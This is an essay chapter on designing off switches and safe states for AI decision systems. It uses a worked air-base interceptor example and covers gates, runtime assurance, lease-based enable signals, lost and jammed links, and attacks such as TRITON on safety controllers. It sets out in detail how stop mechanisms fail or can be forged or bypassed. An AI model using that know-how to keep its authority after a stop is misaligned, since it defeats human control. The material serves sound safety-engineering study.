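For an AI decision system, the choice of safe state comes down to which of these a stop should do:

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Block new actions only | Fast, and easy to reverse after a false stop | Actions already under way continue |
| Recall actions under way | May prevent the harm that prompted the stop | Needs a working link, and the recall can do harm itself |
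| Hand over to a fallback controller | The essential work goes on | The fallback must be ready and good enough |
| Shut down fully | Simple, and suits a system an intruder may control | People lose sight of whatever is still moving |

Nearly every stop should block new actions, because doing so does little harm where idleness is safe, and letting a suspect system keep acting on its own judgement is rarely worth the risk. Whether the stop should also recall actions already under way depends on the action. Cancelling an order that an exchange has not yet matched is harmless, but a weapon diverted in flight will still come down somewhere else.

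A fallback controller usually does the job less well than the AI, which is acceptable if it still does the essential part. It must not depend on whatever failed. If an air-defence crew takes over but its screens show only the AI's labels, the crew will probably repeat the AI's mistake. For aircraft, the Department of Defense guide points to ASTM F3269-17, a standard in which a simple safety monitor checks the complex software and can pass control to a recovery function with predictable behaviour. A human crew is more flexible but gets out of practice when the machine does the work every day.

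A full shutdown is easy to understand and check, but the AI often shares computers, power and screens with things people need even more after a stop. Sensors and displays should normally stay on, along with any link the crew needs to steer machines that are still moving and the means of confirming that the stop worked. If an attacker controls the system, the crew can't fully trust even its displays, and a full shutdown may be better if the crew has another way to see what is happening.

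The system should also keep recording after the stop, because a recording that covers only the suspect decision can miss harm done by the stop itself. Three minutes after the Cruise crash, the car sent its remote staff a 14-second video that showed the collision but left out the dragging. Remote contractors had seen the dragging live, but Koopman recounts that Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco did not clearly establish it until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

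### Actions that nobody can take back

Every action has a point after which it cannot be stopped. For a shell, this is the moment of firing, and for an interceptor at the air base it is 3 seconds before impact. For a share trade, it is when the exchange matches the order, and for an email, when the message reaches the recipient's server. After that point, people can only make up for the action, for example by selling the shares at whatever price the market offers or by sending a correction. When Knight Capital finally disconnected its program in 2012, it still owned the shares the program had bought.

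The stop usually shouldn't make these amends automatically. A program that reversed every recent trade, for example, would send a new burst of orders into the market based on records that may be wrong. A stop should start as few new irreversible actions as possible. Cruise's software broke this rule by starting a new manoeuvre after the car had stopped.

Designers have more freedom before a system goes into service, because they can often move the point of no return. A mail program can hold each message for half a minute before sending it, and a database can mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. An interceptor that accepts steering commands in flight can turn away, unlike a shell. Such features often cost little in civilian software. In weapons they can add weight, expense and a radio link that an enemy may attack.

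Stopping partway through an action with several steps can be worse than finishing it or never starting. If a bank's system halts after taking money from one account and before paying it into the other, the money is in neither. Database programmers avoid this by grouping the steps into a transaction, which either completes or has no effect. Physical actions don't allow that. Above a certain decision speed, pilots continue a take-off even if an engine fails, because too little runway remains to stop. The Department of Defense guide describes a drone that fails to release a weapon and returns with it still attached and possibly armed. The guide recommends a design that lets the crew make the weapon safe on landing.

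The guide also recommends identifying in advance which functions an abort command can stop. For an AI decision system, this means listing every kind of action it can take, the point of no return for each, and what a stop should do before and after that point. If designers cannot work out these details for an action, they have a good reason to require human approval for it.

### The air base's safe state

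When somebody presses the switch at the air base, the launcher stops accepting launch orders from the AI. Every interceptor that can still change course flies to an empty area. The radar and displays stay on, but the displays show the crew plain radar tracks without the AI's labels. The crew can then launch interceptors by hand. Recording continues, and somebody must operate a physical control to turn the AI's authority back on, so that no stray message can do it.

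The base has to choose the empty area in advance. The Department of Defense guide similarly recommends fail-safe zones where a vehicle can land, destroy itself or otherwise end its mission. The base needs unoccupied ground under airspace that friendly aircraft avoid, and probably more than one such area, so that a diverted interceptor doesn't have to cross the approach to the runway. Diversion will not save every target, because in a raid, with the system launching one interceptor a second, up to three may already be too close to impact to turn away.

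This safe state weakens the base's defense by an amount that depends on the size of the attack. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds for each manual launch, 8 to judge the track and 2 to select it and fire. Against one drone, the interceptor hits 30 seconds after detection, when the drone is still 2.8 km away. That is 15 seconds sooner than with the automatic system, because an operator who has decided to fire needs no hold window.

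If thirty drones appear together at 4 km, the last useful launch comes 55 seconds after detection. The automatic system could launch against all thirty in that time, but one operator can launch only five interceptors, so 25 drones get through even if every interceptor hits.

A stop in the middle of the raid does more harm. If it takes effect 40 seconds after detection, about 15 interceptors are in the air, and all of them turn away. The operator has time for one manual launch, and 29 drones get through. If the switch had only blocked new launches, the 15 interceptors would have continued and 14 drones would have got through.

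That is a strong argument for not diverting interceptors already in flight. But the crew would press the switch because it no longer trusted the system's choice of targets, and some of those 15 interceptors might be heading for friendly aircraft. The base therefore makes the switch block new launches and divert the interceptors in flight. If only one track looks odd, the crew can still block or divert that one interceptor and leave the rest of the defence running. Training has to make the difference between the two controls clear.

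The harm from a false stop also depends on how long the defence stays off. If a raid comes about once in a hundred days and restarting takes 15 minutes, the chance of a raid starting during a randomly timed outage is roughly 1 in 10,000. The real risk is higher because false stops are more likely during raids, when the system makes most of its decisions and tired or frightened operators are more likely to distrust it. An enemy might also try to provoke a stop just before attacking. If thirty drones attacked while the system was off, the base would need six operators firing by hand, at five launches each, to match it, and it is unlikely to have that many on shift.

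## Placing the switch between decision and action

Once designers know what a stop should do, they have to decide where in the system it takes effect. At the air base, a stop could halt the AI model, shut down the program that runs it, block its launch orders on their way to the launcher, or cut power to the launcher's firing circuit. The main switch usually belongs in a gate, a simple component outside the AI that every order must pass through and that can block them all.

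### Four possible places

| Where the stop acts | Speed | What it covers | Independence from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Uncertain, since the model may first finish what it is doing | Later outputs only | None |
| The program that runs the model | Usually fast, but slow on an overloaded computer | Anything the program has not yet sent | Weak, because they share a computer |
| The gate | Very fast | Every action that has to pass through it | Strong, if it has its own processor and power |
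| The machine's power | Very fast | Everything the machine does, including what people want it to do | Strongest |

Telling the model to stop relies on the model, which has just misjudged something. Shutting down the program around the model avoids that problem, but it cannot recall an order the program has already sent. Cutting the power works whatever the software is doing, but at the air base it would also prevent the crew from firing by hand. A gate can block the AI's orders while letting the crew's through.

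Power cuts are still useful as a backup. The Department of Defense guide recommends at least two independent safety features on an uncrewed weapon, each able to prevent a launch by itself. Independence matters more here than the quality of either part. If each feature fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times more often. Adding a third feature on the same power supply would hardly help.

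### What the gate has to be like

A gate works only if every action has to pass through it. This is easy to arrange on a launcher with one cable, but engineers also have to look for maintenance ports, test consoles and other systems that can send launch orders. For a software agent, the gate is often the component that holds the passwords, so the agent cannot log in anywhere by itself.

The gate needs its own processor, and changing its rules should require physical access, so that the AI cannot alter it. The Department of Defense guide gives the example of a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its autonomous navigation. The gate also needs its own source of information. For example, it should read a target's position from the radar, because it can't catch an error in the position if it gets that position from the AI.

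Engineers should be able to check the gate completely. A gate that tests five yes-or-no conditions has 32 combinations of answers, and only one of them should let an action through. Engineers can try all 32, along with values just above and below each distance or time limit. A model that reads radar and camera data has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

The gate should let actions through only while it keeps receiving an "enable" signal from the crew. Pressing the switch interrupts the signal, and so does a cut cable or a dead battery. If the switch sent a stop message instead, a broken cable or crashed console could keep the message from arriving, and the AI would carry on. The signal should be a pulse, because a short circuit could hold a constant voltage on the line after someone had pressed the switch. Over a radio link, the signal can be replaced by a lease, a permission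 that expires unless someone renews it.

A gate like this fails closed, meaning it blocks everything when it breaks, so a loose connector can shut down the defence during a raid. Two enable lines, either of which is enough to enable the gate, would make this happen less often, but a fault that kept one line live would then stop the switch from working. Three lines with a majority vote can tolerate one fault of either kind, but they add more parts to check.

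For weapons, the Department of Defense guide also recommends keeping power away from the firing circuit until somebody intends to fire, so that an electrical short or a false radar image cannot cause a launch. Arming and firing should require separate messages, triggered by separate actions in the right order, and at least one message should come from outside the launching vehicle. The guide rules out AI control of the circuits that release the weapon.

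### When blocking everything is not enough

Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, need a fallback controller as well as a gate that blocks actions. For such systems, the computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor watches the system and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

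Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity" with a program that sorts lists. Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but verified. A third program, small and verified, lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. It also runs a timer and quickly checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one does the job. The output is always correct, no matter who or what does the fast sorting.

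An aircraft is a harder case because nobody may be able to tell whether a particular steering command is right. Sha avoids that judgment by having the monitor check the state the command would lead to. The monitor allows the command only if the simple controller could still recover from that state.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar design. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

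According to Sha, engineers have to prove that faults in the complicated software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. A gate has to meet the same conditions.

Such designs are generally called runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues survey them in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) and note that checking the safety part does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the check when the main controller changes, which is a large advantage for AI models that developers update often. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence, and they still expect some confidence in the main controller.

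ASTM F3269, the runtime-assurance standard for uncrewed aircraft, allows several recovery functions at once. An aircraft might have separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones, and these can conflict. One experimental design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a no-fly zone while climbing away from the ground. A single combined function could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more time and money to develop.

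Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a "latched" one waits for a further condition, such as a reset by a person. The air base's stop is latched, because somebody has to operate a physical control to restore the AI's authority.

### A switching rule worked through

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. The survey uses a car driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no brakes can save it. The car is safe only while the distance left is at least its stopping distance. With position x (negative before the wall), speed v towards the wall and a maximum braking rate of 1 unit, this is

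−2x − v² ≥ 0

In ordinary units, and with a delay t before the brakes act, the rule becomes

d ≥ v² ÷ (2a) + v × t

where d is the distance to the wall and a is the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car needs 40 + 10 = 50 metres. The monitor can ignore everything the main controller does until the car is 50 metres away, and then it has to brake. At 30 metres per second the distance is 105 metres.

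The result depends on the assumed braking rate. On a slippery road that allows only 2 metres per second squared, the car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 110 metres to stop, so a monitor set to 50 metres would let it hit the wall. Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue more generally, in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that bounding an AI's behaviour can support a strong claim that anything it does within the bounds is safe, but that the claim depends on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true. A designer can add a margin, but a larger margin causes more unnecessary interventions.

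A fallback controller simple enough to verify may be too crude to be useful. In the original Simplex design, engineers have to trust both the fallback and the monitor that decides when to use it. The Black-Box Simplex design that Mehmood (2021) describes allows an unverified fallback. The fallback proposes a whole sequence of commands in advance, and the monitor checks the sequence and stores it if it passes. If a later proposal fails the check, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. The monitor is more complicated than in the original design because it has to predict where each sequence leads.

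### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known working example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the danger and given the right order, but the only person who could carry it out was unconscious.

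According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system keeps calculating the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up. When that path, plus a margin, would touch the ground, the system takes over. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots trusted because it matched their training.

The designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. According to the survey, this order proved critical to the system's acceptance, even though its purpose was to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an intervention is not a nuisance if it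 comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported that by April 2022 the Air Force credited its automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Together these figures imply that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths, though this is an estimate of its potential, not a measured result.

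Auto GCAS monitors the aircraft's path regardless of who is flying, so the same method could supervise an AI pilot. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, which helped them trust it, according to the survey. But an AI pilot should not be able to switch off its own monitor, so that control has to belong to a person.

The other feature is how the system responds to a failure. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if one of its supporting systems has failed, since faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. A launcher's gate should do the opposite and block the launch if there is doubt, because a recovery manoeuvre is itself dangerous, while blocking usually is not.

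### AI pilots in separate software

The US Air Force also tests AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16. A human pilot and an engineer sit in the cockpit "not as operators but as overseers", according to Airman Magazine's *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development*. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said testers check whether the AI follows the same rules as human fighter pilots, first in simulation and again when it flies the aircraft.

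A safety pilot on board is an unusually strong off switch. The pilot sees and feels what the aircraft is doing, can take over without a radio link, and is trained to do so. The pilot also shares the danger and has little else to do. Using a safety pilot is a sensible way to test an AI, but uncrewed aircraft cannot have this safeguard.

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will work alongside crewed fighters. In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter acquisition, distinguishes the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying from the "mission autonomy" that directs it. A government-owned standard defines the interface between mission software and aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes tests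 in which software from Collins flew on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that each company's software has since flown both aircraft.

The YFQ-44A has also changed from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a single flight, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. Presumably the flight software kept the aircraft stable during the change. If so, a stop could remove the AI's authority in the same way and leave the flight software to fly a holding pattern, which Hobbs and colleagues mention as a typical safe state for aircraft that cannot hover.

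The interface is a natural place for a gate because the mission software's commands have to cross it. But the Air Force's stated reasons for the separation are competition between suppliers and faster updates. An interface that passes on every valid command still needs checks and a way to cut the AI off.

Separating the AI also means trusting the simpler layer, which can fail. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss, though nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed in May after safety reviews and software changes. Disconnecting the mission software would not have corrected the autopilot's error. Because safety depends on the trusted layer, it needs more testing than the AI.

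### Why added switches often fail

Adding a gate to a system designed without one is much harder. Suppose a contractor adds a button to an air-defence cabinet and wires it to the main power supply. Pressing it stops the AI but also cuts power to the crew's screens and the radio link to the interceptors, so the crew can neither see nor divert interceptors already in the air. A gate that needs power to block orders is even worse, because if its supply fails while the launcher runs on a battery, the launcher may still accept orders.

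The switch and the system it is supposed to stop share software just as often. A contractor may add the gate as a module in the AI's own program because this is cheap and needs no new hardware. A crash or a careless update can then disable both the gate and the AI. Knight Capital lost the protection of its order counter in much this way. The Department of Defense guide recommends physically and functionally separating safety software from other software. It also recommends storing important safety data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before use.

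An added gate can also miss some routes to the launcher. An installer may put it on the main cable and overlook a supplier's remote maintenance connection, or a neighbouring command post that can order a launch. Drawings don't reliably show such routes, particularly in old equipment, so a better check is to activate the stop and then try to operate a disarmed launcher through every connection anyone can find.

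A missing manual path is perhaps the easiest fault to overlook, because it causes no trouble until somebody presses the switch. When a new AI system replaces the old consoles, the launcher may accept orders only from the AI's computer. The crew must then choose between a suspect defence and none, and will probably hesitate to press the switch. Restoring a manual path can cost more than the gate because it needs displays, controls and regular practice as well as a cable.

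If a supplier sells the whole system as a sealed unit, the buyer may be able to control only its power supply. Cutting the power is then better than having no off switch. But if the machine must keep working after the AI is stopped, the buyer should make sure the contract requires a gate and a manual path.

### The air base's gate

At the air base, the gate is a small computer beside the launcher with its own processor and battery. It lets an order from the AI through only if all of these are true:

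- the crew's enable signal is arriving on at least two of three lines;
- the order is valid, recent and addressed to this launcher;
- the crew's display has shown the decision for 20 seconds;
- the target is outside every no-fire zone;
- at least 5 seconds have passed since the last launch.

The gate itself sends each decision to the display and starts the 20-second clock, so the AI cannot launch at a target that the crew has not seen. Pressing the off switch interrupts all three enable lines. It also opens a relay that cuts power to the AI's firing line, which blocks a launch independently of the enable lines. The crew's manual console has its own firing line, so it still works when the AI and the gate are switched off.

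The no-fire zones cover the approach to the runway and other places where friendly aircraft fly. The gate takes the target's position directly from the radar and compares it with a stored map. It will block a launch at a helicopter on approach even if the AI classifies the helicopter as a drone with complete confidence. The gate does not protect friendly aircraft outside these zones, and a radar error would give both the gate and the AI wrong data.

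An enemy who learned where the zones were could send drones through them, so the base keeps the runway zone active only while friendly aircraft are using it. This requires a reliable message from the control tower, and the zone stays on if the message fails. Operators can fire into a zone by hand after a warning and a second confirmation, because a drone may follow a friendly aircraft in.

The guide describes another kind of zone, which moves with the weapons. In its example, a self-defence weapon fired just after an offensive weapon launched, and the two collided. The base's gate similarly blocks the AI's launches briefly after a manual launch.

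Because the launch limit would let most of a large raid through, the base gives the crew a physical selector with three settings, none of which removes both the launch limit and the 20-second hold window. The normal setting keeps both. The "raid" setting keeps the window and raises the limit to one launch a second. The "close raid" setting drops the window and keeps the normal limit of one launch every 5 seconds.

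The better raid setting depends on how far away the sensors first detect the drones:

| First detection | Launches possible in "raid" | Launches possible in "close raid" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 31 | 11 |
| 3.5 km | 18 | 8 |
| 3 km | 6 | 6 |
| 2.5 km | none | 3 |
| 2 km | none | 1 |

Dropping the hold window helps only when the drones first appear closer than 3 km. If they appear farther away, the crew can launch more interceptors by keeping the window and launching faster. It helps the crew to know this beforehand, because frightened people will be tempted to drop every delay at once.

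In the "close raid" setting, the launch limit has to replace the hold window. Suppose the AI starts choosing wrong targets, launches as soon as it shows its first decision, and launches again at seconds 5, 10 and 15. It has then made four wrong launches by second 17, when the median stop takes effect. A 30-second stop comes after six wrong launches, and the slowest 5% of stops take at least that long. Without the limit, at one launch a second, there would be about 17 wrong launches before the median stop and about 30 before the 30-second stop.

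The crew can divert some of them, since each interceptor accepts a new course for the first 17 seconds of its flight. The median stop arrives 17 seconds after the first launch, so about half of all stops come too late to divert the first interceptor. If a stop takes 30 seconds, the crew can no longer divert the interceptors launched at seconds 0, 5 and 10, but can still divert the other three. The limit therefore caps the harm, but it saves the first wrong target less often than the hold window does. The base should use this setting only when it is confident that no friendly aircraft are nearby.

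Simplex suggests one more check, which is whether the crew could really take over. With 10 seconds for each manual launch and 20 for the interceptor's flight, one operator facing n drones at the same distance d from the base needs

(d − 1,000) ÷ 40 ≥ 20 + 10 × n

with d in metres. This simplifies to d ≥ 1,800 + 400 × n. If the AI freezes without deciding about a single drone, the system has to alert the operator before the drone comes within 2.2 km. For five drones, the distance is 3.8 km. For six it is 4.2 km, which is farther than the sensors can detect them.

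One operator is never an adequate fallback against six or more drones arriving together. The base then depends on an AI that its crew cannot fully replace, which the Simplex rule would not allow. The base could add operators or use a simple automatic controller with fixed rules, which would launch at anything approaching through areas closed to all friendly aircraft. It would make cruder choices than the AI, but engineers could check it fully, and the crew could switch to it without giving up the defence.

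## Getting the stop order through a lost, jammed or hijacked link

The air base's gate stands beside the launcher, some distance from the crew's switch in the control room, and a cable between them can break. Interceptors in flight are harder to reach because only a radio link connects them to the crew, and an enemy can jam it. The designers need a rule for what each machine does when the stop order can't get through.

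### Stopping by message and stopping by silence

The launcher's gate lets the AI act only while the enable signal keeps arriving, so the AI stops if the signal is lost. Other machines keep running until they receive a stop message. When a link breaks, the first design can stop the AI when nobody ordered it, while the second can miss a real stop order.

Freight trains have long braked automatically when they lose the signal that holds their brakes off. That signal is air pressure in a pipe along the train, so if the train breaks in two, the pressure drops and both halves brake.

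A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. A dead-man control, such as a pedal in a train cab, stops the machine when a person releases it. A lease is a permission that expires a fixed time after its last renewal. It can replace the gate's enable signal over radio, and the machine times the expiry itself.

Designers can renew a lease with either a heartbeat from the crew's console or a signal from a dead-man control. The heartbeat would continue even if everyone had left the room. The dead-man control shows that somebody is there, but a person can hold down a pedal without paying attention.

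### How long a lease takes to end

Suppose the console sends its last renewal at time t. With a lease of length L, the AI's power to launch ends no later than

t + L + e

where e is the clock error. Pressing the switch ends the renewals, so the launcher stops accepting the AI's orders within L + e of the press. With a 4-second lease renewed every half-second over a working link, the delay is between 3.5 and 4 seconds.

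If each renewal carries an expiry time that the launcher checks against its own clock, clock error can lengthen the lease. A cheap quartz clock might drift by 50 parts in a million, which is 0.2 milliseconds over a 4-second lease but 4.3 seconds over a day. After a day without correction, a 4-second lease could last more than 8 seconds. The launcher can avoid this by counting from the moment a renewal arrives, but then a renewal that has waited 3 seconds in a radio's queue extends the lease by 3 seconds, perhaps after someone has pressed the switch.

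Having the launcher start the exchange solves both problems. It sends the console a fresh random number, the console returns it, and the lease runs from the moment the launcher sent the number. Only the launcher's clock matters, and a late reply gains no extra time.

The console should also send an explicit stop order, which can take effect in well under a second if it arrives. If it does not arrive, the lease limits how long the system can keep running.

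### False stops and the length of the lease

A short lease ends sooner but lapses by accident more often. Suppose renewals go out every 0.5 seconds and the link loses 10% of them, each independently of the others. A lease of just over 2 seconds lapses only when four renewals in a row go missing. The console sends 7,200 renewals an hour, and each run of losses begins after a renewal that arrived, so the expected number of false lapses an hour is

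7,200 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.65

A 4-second lease lapses only after eight losses in a row. The same formula with 0.1⁸ gives about one false lapse in 15,000 hours, which is 10,000 times rarer than with the 2-second lease. The shorter lease must last just over 2 seconds, because at slightly under 2 seconds the fourth renewal would arrive too late. Three losses in a row would then end the lease, and it would lapse 6.5 times an hour.

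Real links often lose messages in bursts, for example when a truck parks in front of an antenna. Suppose the link still loses 10% of renewals overall, but each loss has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The link then has about 144 bursts of losses an hour, averaging five messages each.

| Lease | False lapses an hour, independent losses | False lapses an hour, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
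| 1 s | 65 | 115 |
| 2 s | 0.65 | 74 |
| 4 s | 0.00006 | 30 |
| 8 s | practically none | 5 |

When losses come in bursts, the 4-second lease lapses every two minutes instead of once in 15,000 hours. Bringing the rate back to about 0.7 lapses an hour would take a 12.5-second lease. Jamming is the extreme case of a burst. A strong enough jammer blocks every renewal while it runs, so any lease shorter than the jamming will lapse. The independent-loss formula is useful for ordinary interference, but a designer who relies on it in wartime will badly underestimate false stops.

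### Flight termination on test ranges

Test ranges have to stop missiles and drones that go off course, sometimes when most of the vehicle has already failed. The vehicles therefore carry a flight termination system, separate equipment that ends the flight on a safety officer's order. The system may break open a rocket motor or move an aircraft's control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide.

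The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share, requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. The radio signal must be at least 12 decibels, or about sixteen times, stronger than the receiver needs in 95% of directions around the vehicle. The receiver acts on a "terminate" command only after a valid "arm" command, so a single stray message cannot end a flight.

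Vehicles can also carry a fail-safe that ends the flight if the expected signal is lost for too long. A timer runs whenever the receiver does not detect the signal, and in newer receivers one valid command resets it. This is effectively a lease. The standard bases the timer's length on the vehicle's performance, presumably because a faster vehicle travels farther before the timer runs out. A target drone flying at 250 metres per second would cover 2.5 km during a 10-second timer, so the range would need at least that much empty space around it.

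The fail-safe also responds to a loss of power, and it has to act while the equipment still has enough power to work. The standard sets that trigger at half the time the protected component can survive without power. Any system that stops when it no longer receives a signal needs a similar reserve if reaching its safe state takes energy.

To reduce false terminations, the standard lets engineers connect two receivers so that each blocks the other's fail-safe for as long as it has contact. The vehicle then terminates for loss of signal only when both receivers have lost it, so one broken receiver can't destroy a healthy vehicle. Jamming would cut off both receivers, and the vehicle would still terminate. The fail-safe must never block a direct order to terminate.

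Newer systems can make the decision on board. An autonomous flight termination system compares the vehicle's position and behaviour with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. Nobody can jam the stop order, because it doesn't travel over a radio link. But the system needs the vehicle's position, so the standard requires at least two independent tracking sources, with gaps of no more than three seconds. Range safety officials must specifically approve each mission, vehicle and range before the automatic system can replace the radio command.

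Like other automatic stops, it catches only what engineers defined beforehand, so a missile that stays inside its permitted corridor while heading for the wrong target would pass every check.

### What drones do when they lose contact

Crashing a drone on purpose may be acceptable over an empty range but not over a town. Most larger drones instead fly a lost-link procedure, a pre-programmed route that typically takes them back to base, where operators can regain control over a short-range link. The procedures vary by aircraft and mission.

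The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, part of the US instructions for air traffic controllers, lists what a lost-link procedure should contain, including the route, the altitudes, the points where the drone will circle, and planned places to end the flight if recovery isn't feasible. Controllers need this information to keep other aircraft out of the way.

People nearby also need to know when a drone has lost contact. It was reasonable for the jammed Switchblade to circle, but the Ukrainian crew that shot it down did not recognise that it was friendly and out of contact.

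### The military dilemma

If a weapon stops when it loses its link, an enemy can disable it with a jammer, and one jammer may disable every weapon that uses the same link. Letting the weapon continue without a link avoids this, but then nobody can recall it if the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft or a ceasefire begins. Jamming is most likely during an attack, which is also when the defenders most need their weapons and are most likely to make mistakes.

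The Department of Defense guide lists lost communications and obeying unauthorised parties, such as enemy operators, among its safety concerns. A careless fix for one can worsen the other. For example, a receiver that accepts garbled messages is harder to jam but easier to deceive.

Whether a weapon should continue or stop when its link goes silent depends on how much harm it can do before it runs out of fuel, ammunition or targets. Continuing is easier to defend for an interceptor that flies for 20 seconds towards a target the crew has already had time to check than for a drone that can hunt for hours. Stopping makes sense when the attack can be delayed, such as a strike on a building.

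Designers can also choose a rule in between. A weapon that loses contact could finish an engagement that a person has already allowed but start no new ones, or it could continue only inside a set area for a set time. Either rule would limit the harm from a wrong decision. An enemy could still weaken the force by jamming but could not disable it immediately. Whoever launches the weapon must choose the rule beforehand, because nobody can change it once the link is lost.

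### Forged and replayed orders

An attacker who can transmit on the link might forge a stop order, forge a renewal, or record a genuine message and play it back later. A forged stop order causes a false stop, but a forged renewal is usually worse because the AI keeps its power to act after the crew has pressed the switch.

The usual protection is a secret key that the console and the launcher share. The console uses the key to compute a short code from each message, and the launcher rejects any message whose code doesn't match. A recorded message has a valid code, so each message also includes a fresh random number, which the launcher accepts only once to prevent replay.

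If the machine stops when the link goes silent, strict checks on stop orders gain little, since an attacker who can transmit can probably jam the link as well. The lease renewals that keep the machine running need the protection, and the console can add it automatically without delaying the operator. If the machine continues on silence, a forged stop order could stop it when jamming could not, so stop orders need protection too. A wrong or expired key could then make the launcher reject a genuine stop, whereas with a lease the same mistake would only let the lease lapse and stop the machine.

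American freight trains use a radio link without this protection to connect the locomotive to a device on the last car that can apply the brakes. The messages carry a checksum, which catches transmission errors but does not prove who sent them. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that a nearby attacker could send brake commands that stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The agency knew of no public cases of such an attack, and the rail industry is working on replacement equipment.

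### Attacks on the switch itself

In 2017, attackers got into the emergency shutdown equipment of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia (Fox Business, *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting* describes an indictment against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that the malware, which investigators call Triton, was meant to disable the safety system while everything appeared to work normally. The department says it instead caused a fault that set off two automatic emergency shutdowns.

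The TRITON malware gave the attackers complete remote control of a plant's safety system, and they could have caused deaths if the plant had then entered an unsafe state, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Bugs in the malware made several safety controllers detect an anomaly, and the plant automatically went to its safe state. The controllers' fault response protected the plant only because the attackers had made mistakes.

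The attackers used the malware in June and again in August, so the plant evidently had not removed them after the first attempt. This is a good reason to investigate an unexplained false stop before resetting the system, since the stop may be the first sign of tampering.

The FBI recommends keeping safety controllers in locked cabinets on an isolated network. It also recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller's key switch is set to allow reprogramming. The air base's gate needs the same precautions. Without them, an attacker could make the gate report that it had blocked a launch while letting the launch through.

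### Easy stopping and secure stopping

Security checks can make a switch slower to use. Typing a password might take an operator 5 seconds, and the median stop at the air base comes only 3 seconds before launch.

Unauthorised people can trigger a stop switch that has no security. Poland's railways have an emergency radio signal that halts trains remotely. Over a weekend in August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains, and a simple walkie-talkie seemed to be enough to send them, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The authorities arrested two men that Sunday. Two days later, unauthorised signals stopped another 25 trains, Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reported.

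An open signal is also useful because people who see something on the track can stop a train without asking anyone. Perez similarly notes that an escalator's stop button works quickly because anyone may press it, but this invites unjustified stops too. How much security to add depends mostly on the harm a false stop would do, which is a delay for train passengers but may be the loss of the base for an air defence system.

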